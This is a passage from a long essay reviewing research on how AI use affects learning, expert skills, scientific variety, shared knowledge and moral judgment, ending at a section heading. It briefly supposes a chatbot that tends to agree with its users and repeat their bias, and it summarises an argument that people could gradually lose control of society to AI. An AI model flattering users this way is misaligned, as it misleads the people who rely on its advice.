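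A few later studies cover longer periods. André Barcaui gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used ChatGPT scored about 58%, and those who had not scored 69%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. The setting is much more realistic, but nobody assigned the students to use AI, so something else that changed in those years could explain part of the result. FutureEd noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

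### Fifteen minutes of fractions

People can get out of the habit of trying in a quarter of an hour, though that is too short a time to lose a skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied orbits, ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first two, some people had GPT-5 to help them solve a series of fraction problems and others did not. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

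In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the others solved 74%. That comparison was unfair because Liu and colleagues had dropped people who got too few of the earlier problems right, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying. So they repeated the experiment with 667 new people and decided whom to drop using a test taken before the AI appeared. This time the AI group solved 71% and the others 77%, a smaller gap of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people again did worse after losing the AI.

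In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. Those who hadn't used it had much the same experience as the group without AI, which solved only 77%, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The gap between the other two figures may also partly reflect such differences. If the AI made no difference to those who asked for hints or didn't use it, those who asked for answers would have solved about 75% without it. On that assumption, asking for answers lowered their score by about ten percentage points.

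The participants got the same pay whether they were right or wrong, and suddenly losing the AI may have annoyed them. Liu and colleagues ask what months of such use would do. We can't tell from their experiments whether the effect would build up or disappear after a few minutes of practice.

### When AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. About half could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3% (0.28 standard deviations, p = 0.021). A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations),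 but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.068).

Some of the gain on the first test may be due to cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during that test. Without the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

One likely reason these students gained, while Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost, is that they were trying to learn. They knew that learning was their main task and that a test would follow, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning $100. They also spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, and shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. Most of them asked the AI to explain things. Only 9% of those who used it, probably six or seven people, used it only to do the work for them. Graders rated this group's first essays far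 above the average for students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote alone a week later. The group is too small to prove much, but the pattern matches what Liu and colleagues found among people who asked for answers.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so experiments do not show that AI harms learning in general. But many of those studies tested specially designed tutors rather than the chatbots students normally use. In six experiments, researchers gave everyone the same AI but steered some people away from simply taking answers. Test scores rose in four of the six.

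The measured benefit of an AI tutor depends on what it is compared with. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a trial with 274 people, in which those who got hints from ChatGPT improved by 17% in mathematics, against under 2% for those who got no help. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of people who got hints written by human tutors, but that isn't enough to show that the two kinds of hints were equally good. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. Pupils whose tutor used Google's LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those with only a human tutor. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before pupils saw them, so the trial doesn't show how well the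 AI would teach alone. In Nigeria, pupils who went to after-school English sessions with an AI and a teacher gained about 0.3 standard deviations over six weeks, but the comparison group had no extra sessions.

AI can also teach people at work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of customer-support agents whose results are consistent with the agents having learned from AI suggestions. In another they cite, senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see why a suggestion was good, which would fit Boyd's point that people with the right background can gain more from being told something.

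### Essays, brain recordings and the Google effect

The study that attracted the most public attention provides weaker evidence than any of the larger trials. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write three short essays, months apart in some cases, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

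Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used nothing wrote with it. The claim that ChatGPT leaves people less able to write alone therefore rests on nine people. In a published comment, Milos Stankovic and colleagues criticised the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results, and how hard it would be for others to reproduce them. Even if the recordings are right, they are difficult to interpret. People probably think less while copying text, but this doesn't show that they have become worse at writing.

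In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people were worse at remembering facts they expected a computer to save, which became known as the Google effect. They also reported that hard questions made people think of computers, but a large project that repeated 21 social science experiments could not reproduce this finding in 2018. The first finding has held up better. In 2021 Sydney Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people did forget saved information more, but only if they had reason to trust that the computer would save it. It is sensible to rely on a dependable record in this way. Because the effect concerns where people keep facts, it is weak evidence about whether they lose the ability to reason.

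### Losing a skill one already has

Endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, are good subjects for studying whether experts lose a skill. This is because hospitals record how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark anything suspicious in the camera's video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a randomised trial in which this help raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

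In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

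The doctors may have become worse at looking, but there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the fall could also be due to changes in the patients or the workload. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations, and it would be surprising if three months undid that much experience. They may have kept the ability to recognise an adenoma but got used to waiting for the AI to point it out. If so, they might recover quickly.

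A Norwegian trial did not find the same fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly from before to after, once adjusted for differences between patients.

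This is good evidence against a large loss, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% to about 31%, which includes both a fall and a rise. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. For the less experienced group, more than a year passed between the first period and the last, and doctors at that stage usually improve with practice. There was no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so we can't tell whether the less experienced doctors would have improved more without it. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

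### Accepting a wrong answer

Someone who still has a skill may not use it when an AI has already given an answer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, on the standard scale for the likelihood of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they thought came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

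The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This is a different problem from deskilling, because the doctors hadn't forgotten in one sitting how to read a mammogram. Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have graded the same images alone. The researchers also made the suggestions wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real system.

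The result in practice depends on how often the AI is right. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. The radiologists surely accepted some wrong suggestions too, but screening still worked better overall.

People can also ignore an AI that is right. In another randomised trial in the review, doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Telling doctors to trust AI less would help them reject bad advice but also lead them to ignore more good advice, so they need to know when to trust it. Training alone may not be enough, since in a further trial bad advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

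Dratsch's results suggest that these problems can make each other worse. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners did. If beginners now learn less because AI reads the scans for them, they may later be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

### For whom, and for how long

The best-supported finding is that beginners learn less when they take answers from AI instead of working them out. Randomised trials with schoolchildren, students and programmers show this loss within minutes. It is less clear whether the loss lasts. Some studies have tested people after a week or several weeks, but none have followed them through years of training. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of use. But it compared different studies,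 so it is weak evidence of how years of use would affect the same person.

The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker. It rests mainly on the Polish study, which covered a few months, and the Norwegian trial didn't confirm it. There is good evidence that experts accept wrong suggestions, and that this happens immediately, but the harm this does outside an experiment depends on the AI. Nearly all of these studies used a chatbot or a system that marks images. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when AI agents do a whole programming task, since the user doesn't have to work out what to ask.

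### What calculators did to arithmetic

One objection is that teachers also worried that calculators would ruin arithmetic, and the damage was small. Hardly anyone now works out square roots by hand or looks up logarithms in a table, and few people miss it. Perhaps people will also stop writing simple code or first drafts themselves, and few will miss that either.

Research on calculators mostly finds that using them doesn't weaken pupils' arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did at least as well at pencil-and-paper arithmetic as pupils who didn't. The exception was fourth grade, at age nine or ten, where regular use seemed to hold average pupils back. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies and found that calculators did not hinder pupils' skills, even on tests that didn't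 allow calculators.

But in these studies, students used the calculator in addition to teaching and practice. In a 2008 experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, it replaced some of the practice. Eight- and nine-year-olds spent one lesson on multiplication problems, either working out the answers or reading them off a calculator. Those who knew little multiplication did better on a later test if they had worked out the answers. The more a child already knew, the less difference working them out made.

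A pupil can also delegate much more of a task to a chatbot than to a calculator. Suppose she has to find how long a 150-kilometre journey takes at 60 kilometres an hour. With a calculator, she still has to work out that she should divide 150 by 60, but she can photograph the question for a chatbot and copy "2.5 hours" without knowing that it required division.

The comparison with calculators therefore holds best for someone who has already learned the skill, or who needs only the result and can tell when it is badly wrong. An experienced statistician loses little by letting an AI format her tables, or even write code she could have written herself, but a student who lets it choose the statistical test skips what the course was meant to teach.

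The same skill can matter to one person and not to another. A programmer who will never use Trio again loses very little by not learning it. But one who must find mistakes in AI-written Trio code has missed the practice he most needed, because Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors.

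## What a field can lose: variety, training and shared knowledge

A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a rare bug may learn little from the answer, but if he never meets that bug again, asking was probably a good choice. A few years ago he might have asked on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, and the next person with the same bug would have found the answer there, whereas now only he sees it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on the site. According to Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the evidence strongly indicates that activity fell because people turned to AI. Programmers as a group now have less to draw on, even though each of them may have chosen sensibly.

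A field can lose variety in the same way. Suppose ten laboratories want to develop a vaccine, and the most promising approach has a 30% chance of working. Each laboratory's best choice is that approach, but if all ten choose it, they will all succeed or all fail, so the chance that anyone succeeds is still 30%. If they tried ten different approaches, each with an independent 15% chance of working, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one worked. Laboratories that ask the same AI which approach to try may well get the same answer.

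### Do scientists study fewer topics?

Messeri and Crockett warned that AI could narrow science without scientists noticing. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, covering biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked it against experts' labels. It picked out about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total. They then compared the range of topics:

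1. A program turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together.
2. In each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random.
3. They found the centre of each batch and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians.

The distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that scientists were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's work. AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data.

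Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading projects 1.37 years sooner. Some of them would probably have done well anyway, but the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

In their abstract, Hao and colleagues write that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Science as a whole loses topics only if AI draws people away from them. If scientists had written the AI papers in addition to everything else, no topics would have been lost, however similar those papers were. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that they miss AI use that a paper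 doesn't mention. Most of their data also predate chatbots.

Perhaps any tool suits some questions better than others. A thousand papers that used electron microscopes would probably cover a narrower range of topics than a thousand random ones. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) provides some evidence that AI differs from other tools. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher among those using AI, whereas papers that reported other methods were about as varied as papers that reported none. But the comparison groups all the other methods together, so papers using a single one of them might be as narrow in topic as papers using AI.

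In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to track how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers differed. In mathematics and physics, the average difference hardly changed after ChatGPT appeared. Computer science papers had been growing more alike for years, and that trend slowed slightly. In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but most of the change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' contributions.

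This is good evidence against a large and sudden narrowing, but the measure would barely change if rare topics disappeared. If a field has 100 equally popular topics and ten of them disappear, the chance that two random papers share a topic rises only from 1% to 1.1%. So papers that use AI seem to cluster, but nobody has shown that AI has made science as a whole narrower.

### Better stories that resemble each other

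In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Other people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people who wrote alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want them. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other, so individual writers had a reason to use AI even though readers got less variety.

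Later experiments suggest that AI may reduce the variety of people's ideas when everyone starts from its suggestions, and increase it when people see those suggestions among many others. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT, and found less variety among the ideas of those who used it. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from AI mixed with ideas from earlier participants. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, but no better.

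*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar output becomes a problem when a few AI systems supply most of what people read and so influence which subjects the public thinks about. Similarity is not a problem in itself, since a thousand people who ask for the boiling point of water should get the same answer.

Scientists also share the time of the people who review their papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before publication) and used a statistical test to detect abstracts written with AI. After an author's first such paper, their output rose by 36% to 60% relative to similar authors who hadn't used AI, depending on the archive. This may overstate AI's effect, because authors who are about to write more papers have more chances to set off the test.

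Papers in more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Editors used to get a rough clue to quality from the writing, and Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who lose this clue will rely more on an author's reputation or university. When an author saves a week by using AI, reviewers have to spend extra hours on the paper.

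### What the laser builders had not written down

A field can also lose abilities that nobody has put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell. He had seen a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary go a whole year without producing a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

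In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. Published papers described how it worked, but Collins found no one who had built a working laser from written sources alone, or with the help of a go-between who had not built one. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, usually through visits or phone calls. Some who had such contact still failed.

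One obstacle was the length of a wire. The laser needs a very fast pulse of current, and a long wire slows the pulse, so the gas sparks instead of glowing evenly. Physicists who copied the layout of a working laser kept the wire short without knowing that it mattered. Someone working from a circuit diagram had no reason to, because the diagram doesn't show how long the wire should be. The first builders couldn't have put this in a paper because they didn't know it either.

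This is why a complete archive may not be enough for a later generation to resume the work. In the 2000s the United States tried to make a nuclear warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last produced in the 1980s. Few records remained and most of the staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material wasn't good enough. They eventually found that modern purification of one ingredient removed an impurity that the material needed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so better records probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

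AI could help here. A system that watched video from every laser laboratory might detect that only laboratories using short wires succeeded. A company can also copy a trained AI exactly, which could preserve a skill that would otherwise be lost when a physicist dies. But the skill remains available only while somebody can run the AI, and people who want to work without the AI still have to learn the skill themselves.

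Beginners usually acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists (people who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 on other teams. This could be harmless, because projects based on data may need fewer people, and junior scientists who used AI were more likely to lead projects later. But Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate beginners' tasks and so interrupt the transfer of tacit knowledge, which can slow long-run growth. A firm that trains a beginner pays the full cost, but another firm may later hire her. If beginners no longer cover some of that cost by doing simple work, each firm has a reason to let the others do the training.

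### How knowledge could collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated how cheap AI answers could narrow what a society knows. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve or take a cheaper one from an AI. The AI samples only from the middle of the curve, covering a little over half of it. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People notice which kind of sample has recently been more valuable, so they can return to the full curve if rare ideas become worth the cost.

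After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. These results depend on Peterson's assumption that each new generation treats current public knowledge as everything there is to know. Without this assumption, society loses some rare ideas at first but the loss doesn't grow. The loss is also small if the AI leaves out only very rare ideas.

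Acemoglu and colleagues built a more general model, in which people choose how hard to study. Good decisions need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. In its simplest version the model works like this:

1. Let X be the precision of general knowledge. The chance that a person's general estimate is close enough is G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
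2. The precision of what a person knows about their own case is Y = s + λe + τ. Here s is what they know at the start, e is their effort, λ is how much they learn from it, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice.
3. A decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough, and effort has a cost. So each person chooses e to make G(X)G(Y) − eᵅ/α as large as possible.
4. Effort also adds a little to what everyone knows, but each contribution is so small that people ignore it when deciding how hard to study.
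5. The world changes, so old knowledge goes out of date. The next generation starts with X′ = 1/(v + 1/(X + ke)), where k is how well people pool what they learn and v is how fast the world changes.

AI advice makes people's own effort less useful, so they study less. The next generation then has less general knowledge, which makes studying even less useful.

In a numerical example with s = 1, λ = 4, k = 25, v = 0.25 and α = 1.2, X settles at about 2.0 without AI, and 63% of decisions succeed. When an AI with τ = 1 is introduced, the first generation to use it cuts its effort by 94%, yet 71% of its decisions succeed. The success rate then drops to 64% in the second generation, 59% in the third and 39% in the eleventh. It keeps falling towards zero, even though the AI's advice about each case does not get worse.

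If α is 2 instead and everything else stays the same, general knowledge falls by only about 9%, and the AI permanently raises the share of successful decisions from 79% to 81%.

The result depends heavily on α, which determines how strongly people react when studying becomes less useful. If an extra hour of study becomes half as useful, people with α = 2 halve their effort, while people with α = 1.2 cut theirs to 1/32 of what it was. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a society with almost no general knowledge stays trapped there only if α is below 1.25. Above that, knowledge never disappears completely, though it can still settle at a low level. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* notes that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds. The experiments on individual skill show that many people try less hard when they have AI, but knowledge would collapse as it does in the first example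 only if most people reacted very strongly.

The model also leaves out general knowledge that AI produces itself, an omission that is hard to accept after AlphaFold2. In an extension that includes such knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues find much the same danger as long as AI can't fully replace human effort, although some general knowledge survives even if people stop studying. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations in the model don't overlap, so no older people are around to teach the young.

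According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the model's remedy is for governments to ban AI agents temporarily so that public knowledge can recover, and then permanently limit how accurate their advice may be. Such a limit could give some patients worse diagnoses, so governments would need very good evidence that α is below 1.25 before imposing it. In the model, better ways of sharing what people learn also always help, and these would be worth pursuing even if the model is wrong. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, gives a reason to avoid relying on one system for everything. In their model, specialised AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

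### What AI could add

AI may also bring more people into a field. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output rose by 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Many in the first group had presumably spent a lot of time struggling with English. If some of them study questions that interest few people in Boston or London, science gains variety even if everyone's prose sounds the same.

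People who use AI also seem to read more widely. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, visitors who came to the preprint archive from Bing opened books 26% more often than visitors from Google did. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors who used AI cited slightly newer and less famous work. Scientists can read more widely while working on the same few problems, so these findings are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues.

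AI could connect pieces of work that people have neglected. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others that blood is unusually thick in Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go cold and numb. Hardly anyone had read both. He suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial later supported this for some patients. Swanson worked largely by hand, but an AI could look for such connections in every field at once.

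A funding agency could also ask AI for ten different approaches to the vaccine and pay each laboratory to try a different one. This would remove each laboratory's reason to choose the same approach as the rest. AI can therefore reduce or increase variety, depending on what people ask for and what they reward.

More capable AI might by itself lead scientists to less familiar subjects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. Moderately good AI makes familiar subjects easier to work on, so scientists stay with them. They turn to more novel research only when AI becomes good enough. If that is right, studies of older AI could be poor guides to the effects of later AI. But scientists whose careers depend on citations will still have a reason to work on heavily cited subjects.

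### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this kind of argument to society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose control of their future through many small and reasonable decisions to delegate, without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists.
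2. AI will become better or cheaper than people in most of these roles.
3. A company or country that keeps using people will fall behind its competitors, so most will replace them.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
5. People will then have less power to reverse the change, partly because they will no longer understand the institutions well enough to see what has gone wrong.

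Some historical evidence supports the first step. Rulers who needed taxes often had to give taxpayers a say, and some political scientists think governments with plenty of oil money listen to their citizens less.

One objection is that people can keep power without being useful. Retired people do no paid work, yet governments in many countries are very careful not to cut their pensions, because retired people vote. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive whose job they couldn't do. If AI systems do what their users want, citizens could ask them to watch the government, explain its actions and help them organise against it. On this view, people would see the danger coming and still have the votes and property to stop it.

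This is a strong objection to the claim that people will lose power simply because they stop working, but it is weaker against the fifth step. Pensioners can tell when their pension falls, but a citizen who relies on an AI to judge whether the government still serves her has to know that the AI's answer is true. She could compare several systems from rival companies, which would help if they didn't all make the same mistakes or have the same interest in reassuring her. Otherwise she would need people who understand government well enough to check their answers, and each of those people would have had to spend years learning to do something an AI could already do.

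## Moral, personal and political judgment

Suppose those years of learning made no practical difference, because an AI judged governments more accurately than any person could and people could tell that it did. For most kinds of knowledge, an AI that reliable would leave people no reason to judge for themselves. Few people would work out train times if the timetable was always right. The best candidates for exceptions are questions of right and wrong, choices a society makes together, and some of the things people do in their own lives.

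### Eleanor and the question of meat

Alison Hills, who lists the abilities that understanding involves, thinks moral questions are an exception. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, she describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend, who says eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her because she is usually reliable. Many philosophers find this troubling, but they would not be troubled if Eleanor had asked a biologist whether fish feel pain.

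Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains what she thinks is missing. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. An action has moral worth if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, a person has to grasp them.
3. Taking someone's word that an action is right doesn't usually give a person that grasp.
4. So someone who does the right thing only on another person's word acts rightly, but the action lacks moral worth.
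5. A good person acts for the right reasons, so adults have strong reasons to think moral questions through for themselves.

Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change because someone told him to. He means well, but he isn't responding to the fact that the money belongs to the customer.

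The customers get the same change from all three, so whatever is missing makes no difference to them. But Hills also argues that understanding has a practical use, because it helps people judge other cases. If meat is wrong because farmed animals suffer, then eggs from caged hens may be wrong too, and eating a deer killed by a car may be fine. Eleanor can't work this out from her friend's conclusion alone. She could ask about each case, but only if she noticed that it raised a moral question.

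### Asking a friend about the wedding

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that relying on other people's moral judgment is no worse than relying on their judgment about anything else. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and ask a friend whose judgment they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more than Sara's. This is sensible because the couple will have to pay whatever their parents don't, which could bias their view of what is fair. Thinking about it longer might only help them talk themselves into the answer they want. Sliwa adds that some people are better at noticing when a remark is sexist, much as experienced doctors are better at reading X-rays, and that others can learn by relying on them.

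Sliwa thinks the problem in Eleanor's case is that the question is controversial. Thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about eating meat, and if Eleanor had asked a different sensible friend, she might have come away believing the opposite. Sliwa compares this with a painting that some experts think is a Monet and others think is a fake. Whether it is a Monet isn't a moral question, but the owner still can't settle it by asking one expert.

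Sliwa also disagrees about moral worth. Someone who asks for advice because she wants to do the right thing is already acting well, and it seems odd to worry about earning full moral credit when what ultimately matters is doing what is right. Suppose Eleanor gets 70% of her hard moral decisions right alone and 95% with a good adviser. In twenty decisions that affect other people, she would do wrong about six times alone and about once with advice. The people wronged by the five or so mistakes that advice would have prevented could reasonably object that she should have asked.

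Hills concedes a good deal of this. A temperate person can stop after one glass of wine, but people who know they won't stop may do better not to start. Similarly, some people should find someone who can tell them what is right and follow that advice. She still thinks this is less than ideal. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), replies that something can be less than ideal without being bad, and that people wouldn't necessarily understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. Eleanor can believe her friend now and look for the reasons later. Hills and Sliwa mainly disagree about how much it matters if she never looks for them.

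### When the adviser is an AI

If Sliwa is right about controversy, Eleanor shouldn't settle the question by asking a chatbot once, and people often say they wouldn't want to. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) reports that most people are comfortable with AI making data-based decisions but doubt that it can make moral ones. In experiments, however, people follow AI's advice.

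In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each person first read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022 about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of these answers advised for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers analysed the replies of 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

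| Advice people saw | Said pushing was right after advice for it | Said pushing was right after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "A moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "A moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a very large difference, but the researchers detected no effect from the arguments. People may still have relied on reasons, because the dilemma is simple enough for them to supply their own once they know the answer. Every participant saw some advice, so we can't tell how far each answer moved people from what they would have said without it. Krügel and colleagues ran the experiment in May 2023, and by the time they wrote it up, ChatGPT no longer took sides on this dilemma.

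In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied advice about everyday choices between helping oneself and helping others. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found both equally persuasive. In a second study, an AI that had just given inappropriate and rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply by whether it seems good enough.

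This makes it harder to use Sliwa's argument to defend relying on AI. She thinks people may rely on an adviser if they have reason to believe it is reliable on the question at hand, for example because they have seen it judge well before. The people in the second study had seen how well the AI judged, but this made no difference to them. A chatbot has no financial stake in Tom and Sara's wedding, but if it tends to agree with its users, it may repeat their bias. Tom and Sara could check for this by asking again as if they were Tom's parents.

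A better AI might avoid these problems. If it were reliably right about controversial moral questions, Sliwa would have no objection to Eleanor's asking it, while Hills still would. But Eleanor would need some reason to believe that it was right, and nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check it against, like the one the organisers of CASP have for proteins. It would be some evidence of reliability if an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 concluded that slavery was wrong. Otherwise the AI would have to convince people by giving reasons, and people who saw the force of those reasons would no longer just be taking its word. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative and they don't simply defer.

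### Announcing the winner without a vote

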